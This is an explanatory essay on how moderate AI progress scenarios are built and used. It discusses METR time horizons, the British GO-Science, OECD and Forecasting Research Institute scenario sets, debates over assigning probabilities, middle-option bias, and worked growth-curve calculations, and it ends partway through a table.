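# Moderate scenarios in AI forecasting: how they are built, tested and used

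## What a moderate AI scenario is

An AI progress scenario describes one way artificial intelligence could develop by a given date. It covers what the systems can do, how much computing power supports them, who uses them and for what. Governments, research institutes and AI developers usually write such scenarios in sets because nobody knows how AI will develop. A typical set ranges from a scenario in which progress stalls to one in which AI systems take over much of AI research and progress keeps accelerating. A moderate scenario lies between these, and planners often treat it as the future to expect.

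The range of plausible outcomes is wide even over a few years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy run short. It could continue at current rates, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The OECD, the British government and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, have also published sets of scenarios that extend to 2030.

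### Scenario, forecast and baseline

The meaning of the following statement depends on what someone uses it for: "At the end of 2030, AI systems complete most well-specified software projects that would take a skilled engineer a month, and people still choose the projects and answer for the results."

As part of a scenario, the statement must be consistent with the rest of the story. The writer must work out how much computing power such systems would need, why people still choose the projects, and what has happened to junior engineers by then. The writer assigns the statement no probability and has made no mistake if 2030 turns out differently. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive" for this reason.

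A forecaster also has to give the statement a probability, say 60%, and a test that will settle it, such as a named collection of month-long projects and a pass mark. Readers can then check the answer in 2031, and over many such forecasts, the ones given 60% should come true about six times in ten. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of this kind that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, made in January 2026. Cotra predicted how long a software task, measured in human working hours, the best AI system would complete half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative.

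Used as a baseline, the same statement is an assumption in a plan. An education ministry deciding how many programmers to train takes it as given, budgets for it, and compares other futures with it, perhaps without ever having asked how probable it is. A planner can choose an unlikely future as the baseline if preparing for it is prudent enough. More often, the middle scenario becomes the baseline because it looks reasonable, and nobody has estimated its probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Whether moderate progress should be the baseline is disputed.

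### Where scenario planning came from

The method is older than modern AI. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used it in the 1950s, when RAND was a research institute advising the US Air Force. He wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. He had no record of past nuclear wars from which to calculate odds. Kahn took the word "scenario" from the film business, where it meant a plot outline. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, presented a "surprise-free" projection, in which existing trends continued, alongside a number of variations. That projection is arguably a forerunner of today's moderate AI scenario.

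Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, his team presented the company's managers with a scenario in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. The oil shock followed in 1973. Wack cared less about having predicted the event than about whether managers had rethought their assumptions in time to act. Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, advised against sets of three scenarios because readers tend to treat the middle one as a forecast.

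People who study AI took up the method for much the same reason as Kahn: they had little past evidence to calculate from. CFG cites conflicting reports about what AI can do and a pace of change that makes historical analogies unreliable. It borrowed from scenario work at Shell and RAND. Forecasts had not settled much. Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues compare the situation to defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on its probability.

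### The quantities in a scenario

**Compute** is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, usually counted in arithmetic operations. One of the conditions in CFG's scenarios is whether anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10^27 operations. Running a trained model also takes compute, and Bengio and colleagues describe large recent gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

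**Algorithmic progress** means improvements in method that let the same compute produce a more capable system. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with a third of the compute, the gain is threefold. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists training data, computation and improved algorithms as the main ingredients of predictable progress.

**Effective compute** combines the two by multiplication:

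effective compute = compute × gain from better algorithms

If a developer uses four times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Forecasters can count compute, at least in principle, but they have to infer the algorithmic gain by comparing how much compute an old and a new method need for the same result. Their estimate varies with the result they choose, so two scenarios with identical chips and data centres can have very different amounts of effective compute.

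**Time horizon** is a measure of what comes out at the other end. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR as a way of expressing AI capability in human working time. The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, begins with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An AI system then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, for a task of human length t:

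p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success.

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) repeats METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a b of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure, partly because tasks that short are hard to design and to time. So a scenario that mentions "month-long tasks" without a success rate leaves out much of what a reader needs to know.

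The measure is easy to misread in other ways too. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know little about the project, and its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks.

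By 2026 the best models were also becoming too capable for the test. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published its next results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

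**Adoption** covers how widely people use AI, for which tasks, and how much they let it do unsupervised. It can lag far behind capability. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. They put usage at over half the population in some countries, but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Employers also need more than a high test score. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. Survey respondents expect adoption to stay far behind capability. In the 2023 round of the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full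 automation of labour.

### Three meanings of "moderate"

Writers on AI use "moderate progress" for at least three different things, often without saying which.

A moderate scenario can mean that **the recent trend continues**, but the forecaster has to decide how far back "recent" goes. Wijk and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Over two years, the first rate gives an elevenfold increase and the second a hundredfold one. Cotra faced the same problem in January 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the trend might recently have steepened.

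It can mean that **the recent trend slows**, so systems keep improving but at a lower rate. The same forum post predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Predicting such a slowdown involves a claim about its causes, which needs its own argument.

Or it can mean **the middle option in a set**, in which case the word means little until the reader knows the other options. Bengio and colleagues describe a slowdown, continuation at current rates and an acceleration, so continuation is the middle option. If the set were instead a complete stall, a slowdown and continuation, the middle option would be the slowdown, although nothing about the world would have changed.

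The change is not small under any of these meanings. Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of one working day, and a working year has about 250 days. The figures are invented, and only the doubling time differs between the columns.

| Years from start | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1 | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |
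| 2 | 4 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 8 days | 64 days | 512 days |
| 4 | 16 days | 256 days | 4,096 days |

If the recent doubling time is six months, the middle column continues the current trend. It goes from a day's work to a year's work in four years, and the fourth year alone adds 192 days, three times as much as the first three years together. Halving the growth rate, which most people would call a marked slowdown, still gives growth from one day to more than three working weeks. These trends are usually drawn on a logarithmic scale, where all three columns are straight lines and the middle one looks unremarkable.

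Real series are less regular than this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps, so a steady doubling can hide uneven progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation tried. The stability of the doubling time matters more to a scenario writer. If horizons double every six months, an error of 2.3 in the starting level moves every later date by about seven months, whereas the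 choice between a six-month and a twelve-month doubling time makes a sixteenfold difference after four years.

### Speed of progress and difficulty of alignment

In a well-known 2023 document, Anthropic divided the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. The intermediate ones are easily mistaken for forecasts of middling progress, but the scenarios differ in how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build advanced AI systems that reliably behave as people intend. In the optimistic scenarios, techniques that already existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable.

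Anthropic considered the pace of progress separately and thought very rapid progress more likely than not, which is far from a moderate view. Pace doesn't determine how hard alignment is. Capabilities could advance quickly while alignment proves easy, or slowly while it proves impossible. Observing the pace also reveals little about the difficulty, since by Anthropic's account the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. But pace does matter if alignment is of intermediate difficulty, because the work takes time and faster progress in capabilities leaves less of it.

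## Choosing the set of scenarios and defining the middle one

Choosing a set of scenarios largely determines what "moderate" will mean, because the middle scenario depends on its neighbours. Two sets from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the British government's chief scientific adviser, show how that choice is made. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) came out of a hurried exercise before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026 and describes the method behind both sets.

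### From 32 combinations to five stories

GO-Science first looked for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are important to the future of AI but hard to predict. Population ageing, for instance, would not qualify because it is fairly predictable. With advice from more than 70 experts, GO-Science chose five: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with one another.

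It then gave each uncertainty an axis whose two ends were plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. In the current version, AI systems at the low end of the capability axis automate many digital tasks but struggle with long, open-ended ones. At the high end they outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. Taking one end from each of the five axes gives 32 combinations, each the outline of a possible future.

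Many of the 32 skeletons combine outcomes that could not plausibly occur in the same world. GO-Science found these conflicts by comparing every outcome with every other, a technique called morphological analysis. The technique is efficient because each conflicting pair rules out eight skeletons, since the other three of the five axes can still vary in eight ways. Thirteen skeletons remained. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and GO-Science wrote a narrative for each.

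The vote strongly shaped the final set, since five scenarios can be chosen from 13 candidates in 1,287 ways, and the experts voted for variety, not likelihood. CFG used the same technique on a larger scale. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, then discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG says it dropped worlds with powerful downloadable models but no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such worlds are unlikely. Readers therefore can't infer the odds of a bad outcome from the number of scenarios in a set that go badly.

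The technique also does not produce a middle, because each axis has only two ends. In the British case, the middle came from GO-Science scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis.

### What the 2026 update changed

Much had changed since 2023. GO-Science cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users had quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to around 800 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competitive system at a fraction of Western costs, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

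GO-Science kept its existing uncertainties but, after comments from reviewers, split job losses from adoption to make a sixth axis, because how widely people use AI and what it does to employment are separate questions. The split allowed for two scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", with the same technology but very different labour markets. GO-Science also moved limits on compute and data from the ownership axis to the capability axis, which they affect more directly.

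Four of the five current scenarios are developed from earlier ones, and the fifth, "Augmented Growth", is new. GO-Science had deliberately left largely benign scenarios out of the first set, but this time it wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities. It made room for the new scenario by merging two about dangerous advanced AI into one, "Take-Off".

The most important change for the middle scenario is to "AI Wild West", a world with many suppliers of moderately capable systems. It scored 3 out of 5 for capability in the first set. Its successor, "Open Frontier", scores 1 because GO-Science now presents it as a slowdown, although its AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. A score of 1 stands for the slowest progress that GO-Science considers plausible by 2030, so each score represents more capable AI as the technology improves.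 A department that had chosen "AI Wild West" as its moderate scenario would have been planning for a slowdown three years later. The scores are also approximate. "Slow Burn", the other slowdown, scores 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in the annex that lists the changes.

Britain's GO-Science now sorts the five scenarios into three trajectories. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in the middle trajectory ("Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy"), and accelerates sharply in "Take-Off".

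### Three institutions and their middles

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios. In "Progress Stalls", AI stays roughly where it was in 2025, much as airliners stopped getting faster after about 1960. In "Progress Slows", AI keeps improving, but developers have used up the easy discoveries, as happened with antibiotics. In "Progress Continues", AI changes as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did in the previous five years, and the precedent is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities, and progress speeds up, as it did in DNA sequencing. Because a set of four has no single middle, both "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" belong in the comparison.

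In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used three scenarios in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid one, it competes with the best human workers and can surpass them. An ability counts only if some system has it, is as reliable as a professional, and costs no more to run than a professional would be paid in 2025 for the same working time.

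| | Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Slows | Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Continues | GO-Science: second trajectory | Karger and colleagues: moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in its set | Second slowest of four | Second fastest of four | Middle of three | Middle of three |
| Software and digital work | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Many professional tasks that take a person about a month | All code; tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer | Almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days or less |
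| Research | Structured reasoning at a researcher's level in mathematics and science | Better than experts at many forms of structured reasoning | Important insights behind major advances in biotechnology, materials and energy | Autonomous laboratories with human assistants rapidly improve solar cells or fusion components, without revolutions |
| Robots | Mostly confined to controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses | Some complex tasks in changing surroundings outside factories | Some tasks among people, but not widespread outside industry | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people; taxis drive anywhere a person can |
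| What people still do | Define tasks, supply context, review important decisions | Set goals and limits | Set goals and limits | Run companies, but delegate projects lasting several days |

The British second trajectory and the OECD's "Progress Continues" describe nearly the same world. The two slowdown scenarios are also similar. In both, AI is a useful assistant for clearly defined work lasting up to a few days. But the slowdown is the slowest British scenario, while the OECD set also includes a complete stall, which makes its slowdown a middle case. Progress also slows at different times, soon after 2025 in the OECD version and only after 2028 in the British one. The resemblance between the two sets is weak evidence that either institution is right, because Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British update.

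The "moderate" scenario of Karger and colleagues fits neither scheme. Its research is less ambitious than in the British middle scenario, but its robots are far more advanced. A robot that can do the dishes in any American home, as fast as most people and without guidance, arguably goes beyond even "Progress Accelerates", where robots still mostly do worse than people at jobs they weren't specifically developed for.

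On software, the "moderate" scenario refers to five-day jobs and "Progress Continues" to a month, but their success rates also differ. Suppose "almost all" means that AI completes nine in ten of the five-day jobs. On the curve that METR fits to its test results, using the slope implied by GPT-5's figures, a system that reliable at five days would have a 50% time horizon of about 75 working days, or more than three months. This calculation is rough because freelance jobs are not METR's test tasks, but it is enough to put the "moderate" scenario ahead of "Progress Continues" if the month refers to tasks that AI completes about half the time.

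Each of these scenarios also combines abilities that may not advance together. Karger and colleagues handle this by asking which scenario fits best overall, and Hobbs and colleagues by writing variants. In "Digital-Only AI", AI reasons as well as it does in "Progress Continues", but robots barely improve. In "Forgetful AI", AI still struggles to learn anything that was not in its training data.

### Number, scope and policy

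How many scenarios to write depends on what readers will do with them. In the study by Karger and colleagues, respondents had to forecast economic growth, employment and inequality separately under each scenario, which took them eight hours on average with only three scenarios. A policy team that discusses scenarios in workshops can manage five. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI hits technical limits, and the result is either cheap, useful and widely shared tools or a wave of automated hacking.

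The second choice is whether to describe capability alone or society as well. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios covered only what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep people from using it. This let them separate disagreement about how good AI will become from disagreement about what good AI would do to the economy. A civil servant planning for schools or hospitals needs a description of society too, which the British narratives provide. But when a scenario combines the two, a reader can't easily tell which assumption drives the result. For instance, GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that legal or organisational barriers could prevent this. It prints the three capability trajectories separately in an annex for anyone who wants to combine them with different assumptions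 about society.

Authors also have to decide whether their scenarios include the reader's own policies. Both British sets leave out any intervention by the British government, so that departments can test a policy against a world that does not already contain it. Other governments do act in them. In "Augmented Growth", for example, allied countries agree on safety standards. Leaving out British policy is sensible for testing, but it means that none of the scenarios, including the middle ones, can serve as a forecast for Britain. GO-Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Karger and colleagues instead asked respondents how each of six policies, such as a tax on computing or a job guarantee, would change their forecasts.

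### Whether to attach probabilities

Neither the British nor the OECD scenarios come with probabilities. GO-Science puts likelihoods outside its scope and argues that uncertainty this deep, unlike ordinary risk, cannot be resolved with more data or calculation. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to discount any of their four scenarios. The experts they consulted expected something like the two middle scenarios, though all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Karger and colleagues did collect probabilities, and economists gave the moderate scenario an average of 47.4%.

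Authors have to decide early whether their scenarios can overlap, because it affects how they write them. The scenarios' probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario can come true. The British scenarios overlap on purpose, and GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking which scenario a panel of experts would most often pick at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality, since one will normally be picked most often even if the real world is a mixture.

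Detail is also a problem because it makes a scenario less likely but tends to make it more convincing. A scenario with six independent features, each with an even chance of coming true, has a probability of 1 in 64. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would also occur. The second group gave the higher probability, although the combination can't be more likely than the break alone.

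Climate researchers have already argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by the end of the century. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001) that policymakers could not judge how seriously to take the top of that range without probabilities, and that if experts refused to estimate them, less qualified people would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Future* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observation, and that because nobody can observe the century's politics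 and economics repeatedly, assigning probabilities to the scenarios would suggest knowledge that did not exist.

As Schneider had predicted, others soon made their own judgments about how likely the scenarios were. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and got a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Later, many researchers described RCP8.5, the highest of a newer set of pathways, as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that this presented an increasingly unlikely worst case as the expected future, and the IPCC's 2021 report described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

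Something similar is happening with the British AI scenarios. GO-Science includes an example from the Department of Health and Social Care, which took high AI capability as its baseline and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". This removed both slowdowns and made continued progress, the middle of the original set, the slowest case. The department reasoned that the question for health services was how to deploy advanced AI and get value from it, not whether it would exist. That may be correct, but the scenarios came with no probabilities against which anyone could check the choice.

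Asking for probabilities has its own weakness, because the answers depend on how the authors divide up the future. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people who spread probability over a list of categories lean towards equal shares. Splitting probability equally among the five British scenarios would give a slowdown 40% and a take-off 20%, while splitting it equally among the three trajectories would give each a third, even though nothing about AI has changed.

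How much a scenario needs a probability depends on its use. Stress tests can do without one, because if a policy fails in "Open Frontier", that weakness is worth knowing about at almost any odds. Probabilities are necessary for budgeting, where someone has to decide how much to spend on each possibility. The climate case suggests that when scenario authors don't give probabilities, people who know less about the scenarios estimate them instead. A reasonable compromise is to give probabilities for a few broad outcomes that someone can check in 2030, but not for the detailed narratives, and to explain how the outcome categories were defined.

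### The pull of the middle option

Scenario planners have known for decades that readers tend to favour the middle of a set. Pierre Wack, who had worked at Shell, warned in *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985) against using three scenarios that differ along a single dimension, because many managers will take the middle one as their baseline. Two scenarios have a similar problem if one is plainly optimistic and the other pessimistic, since managers then assume an outcome halfway between them. Peter Schwartz gave the same advice about sets of three. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), he also argued against assigning probabilities in most cases, because he feared that readers would take only the most likely scenario seriously.

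Wack and Schwartz were reporting experience, but experiments on other kinds of choice support them. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people two cameras, priced at $170 and $240, and the choices split evenly. When they added a third at $470, 57% chose the $240 model, which was now in the middle. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found in 1985 that people also treat the middle of a scale as information about what is normal. They asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the lowest answer offered was "up to half an hour", 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when the lowest answer was "up to two and a half hours". These experiments make Wack's observation credible, but they don't show how strong the effect is among officials reading about AI, because none of the participants were planning for new technology.

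If people have a strong tendency to choose the middle option, some of the support for the middle scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues may come from the layout of the question. They offered three scenarios in order of speed, called the second a "middle-of-the-road future", and told respondents that an earlier panel had expected it to be the most popular choice.

The usual way to keep readers from defaulting to the middle scenario is to offer an even number of scenarios. With four, though, a reader can still settle between the inner two, where the OECD's experts placed their expectations. Another way is to vary more than one thing. CFG's main axes are speed and concentration of control, and a reader can't average a world with one dominant developer and a world with many. GO-Science also varies several things, and only two of its five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off", have names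 that refer to speed. But it then sorts all five by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, which puts them back on a single scale with a middle.

Wack preferred what he called "one plus two". The first scenario is the surprise-free future that readers already have in mind, written to show where it is fragile. The other two are different worlds built around the critical uncertainties. For AI, the first would continue current trends and spell out the computing power, investment and new methods this requires. In the second, a conflict over Taiwan might cut off the supply of advanced chips. In the third, AI might keep improving while public opposition keeps it out of hospitals, schools and courts. These two are not simply faster or slower versions of the first, so readers cannot default to a middle scenario.

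## Drawing the capability path

To turn a phrase such as "progress slows" into a curve, a forecaster has to choose a quantity, a starting value and a rule for how the value grows. In Annex D of their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues used the time horizon as the quantity and gave each of their four scenarios its own growth rule. They built the scenarios mainly from published research and expert interviews, not from the curves, which they used to make the scenarios more concrete and consistent. The growth rules matter beyond the OECD because Bengio and colleagues drew on the same scenarios for the *International AI Safety Report*.

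### Four rules for the time horizon

In "Progress Stalls", the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In "Progress Continues", the doubling time stays constant. In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Let H0 be the starting horizon, d the current doubling time and t the time since the start. With a constant doubling time, the horizon is:

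H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

For the slowing and accelerating rules, let r be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one, so r is 1.3 or 0.9. If the first doubling takes d months, the next takes dr, the one after that dr², and n doublings take:

t = d + dr + dr² + … + dr^(n−1) = d(r^n − 1)/(r − 1)

To draw the curve, a forecaster needs the number of doublings that fit into a given time, so the formula has to be turned round:

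n = log(1 + t(r − 1)/d) / log r

The horizon is then H0 × 2^n.

### From 26 minutes to mid-2030

Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They put its 80% time horizon for software tasks at 26 minutes and the doubling time at seven months. June 2030 is 58 months after the release.

Under the constant rule, the horizon doubles 58/7 = 8.29 times in 58 months. It grows 312-fold, from 26 minutes to 8,114 minutes, or 135 hours. Under the slowing rule, it doubles log(1 + 58 × 0.3/7) / log 1.3 = 4.76 times and grows 27-fold, to just under 12 hours. The plateau is twice 26 minutes, or 52 minutes.

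Hobbs and colleagues stop every curve at 43,830 minutes, about one month, because they assume the measure means little beyond that. GPT-5's horizon is 10.7 doublings below this cap. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, those doublings take 47 months, so the accelerating curve reaches the cap in July 2029.

| 80% time horizon | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
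|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 52 minutes | 78 minutes | 85 minutes | 90 minutes |
| August 2027 | 52 minutes | 2.8 hours | 4.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| August 2028 | 52 minutes | 5.1 hours | 15 hours | 50 hours |
| August 2029 | 52 minutes | 8.3 hours | 50 hours | Past the cap |
| June 2030 | 52 minutes | 12 hours | 135 hours | Past the cap |

After a year, the three growing curves are only 12 minutes apart, far less than the error in measuring a single AI system. The slowing curve stays above half the constant-growth curve for more than two years. Anyone using early measurements to tell which scenario is coming true therefore has to look at the growth rate as well as the level. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, but an easy or hard selection of tasks tends to raise or lower every system's horizon together, so the growth rate can still be measured.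 For this reason, Wijk and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one system's horizon.

The calculation assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. Wijk and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times for the two, 204 and 207 days. The calculation also assumes that the first doubling still takes seven months and that only later ones change. If the first doubling already took 30% longer, the slowing curve would end at about 7 hours instead of 12.

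### Infinity by June 2031

The accelerating rule has a strange consequence. Its doublings take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.67 months and so on, and however many there are, their total never exceeds:

d/(1 − r) = 7/0.1 = 70 months

By June 2031 the curve has gone through infinitely many doublings, and the time horizon is infinite. Shortly before that, the doublings come faster than any developer could achieve. The 27th takes less than two weeks, about as long as METR needs to test one model, and the 50th takes about a day.

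Wijk and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, since its success rate might stay above the threshold however long the task. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends entirely on d and r. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling comes 30% faster than the last, their accelerating scenario arrives in 2027, and with 3% it arrives in 2034. They say the same capabilities could still arrive by 2037 without any acceleration.

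Constant growth from 26 minutes would reach a one-month horizon in November 2031, so the last two dates can't refer to that horizon. They fit a horizon of some 450,000 hours, which is about 20 doublings above GPT-5's and more than 200 years of work for one person. So Hobbs and colleagues seem to date their fastest scenario by extending the curve far beyond where they consider it meaningful.

### What counts as a month

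The OECD cap also depends on an odd conversion. Hobbs and colleagues convert minutes into 24-hour days, which makes their month 730 hours long, even though a time horizon counts only hours of human work. Wijk and colleagues use a month of about 167 working hours, so the OECD month is more than four times as long. With a seven-month doubling time, the longer month delays the arrival of "month-long tasks" by 15 months.

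"Progress Continues" is more ambitious on software than it first looks, because its time horizon is in 24-hour days rather than working days. Hobbs and colleagues list a 50% horizon of 24 days for software in mid-2030, and their narrative mentions tasks that take a person roughly a month. Eight doublings of GPT-5's 137-minute horizon give 585 hours, which is 24 days of clock time but 73 eight-hour working days. (The annex also gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, but the results use the correct number.) On software, the scenario is therefore about level with the "moderate" scenario of Karger and colleagues, whose five-day jobs implied a 50% horizon of about 75 working days.

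At 80% success, "Progress Continues" reaches 135 hours, or 17 working days. This is closer to the narrative, in which AI also does such work with high reliability. The choice of success rate matters about as much as the length of the month. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that AI systems reach a given task length at 80% success two doublings, or 14 months, after they reach it at 50%. GPT-5's figures imply a delay of 17 months. Hobbs and colleagues expect 80% horizons to be five to ten times shorter than 50% horizons in other kinds of task, which would stretch the delay to as much as 23 months at the same doubling time.

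### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time by 10% shows how sensitive the 135-hour result is to each. A starting horizon 10% longer gives 149 hours, a doubling time 10% shorter gives 256 hours, and lowering r from 1 to 0.9 gives about 47,000 hours. The opposite changes give 122, 80 and 35 hours, respectively. The starting horizon again matters less than the doubling time, and r matters most because it changes the doubling time repeatedly.

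The inputs are also uncertain to different degrees. GPT-5's starting level is less certain than its 80% horizon of 26 minutes suggests. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger task set raised its estimated 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, although the best systems of 2025 had horizons in that range. It is also hard to say exactly where GPT-5's success rate drops below 80%, because its 80% horizon falls in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Fithian found.

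Yet all this has a modest effect on the curve. If the 80% horizon rose by the same 55% as the 50% horizon, the constant rule would give 210 hours in mid-2030 instead of 135, and every milestone would arrive four to five months earlier.

The doubling time is a bigger problem because it depends on the period measured. METR's 2026 update gives 196 days for 2019 onwards, 131 days for 2023 onwards and 89 days for 2024 onwards. The table applies the constant and slowing rules to each doubling time, starting from 26 minutes.

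| Current doubling time | Constant rule, mid-2030 | Slowing rule (r = 1.3), mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as in the OECD paper | 135 hours | 12 hours |
| 196 days | 223 hours | 14 hours |
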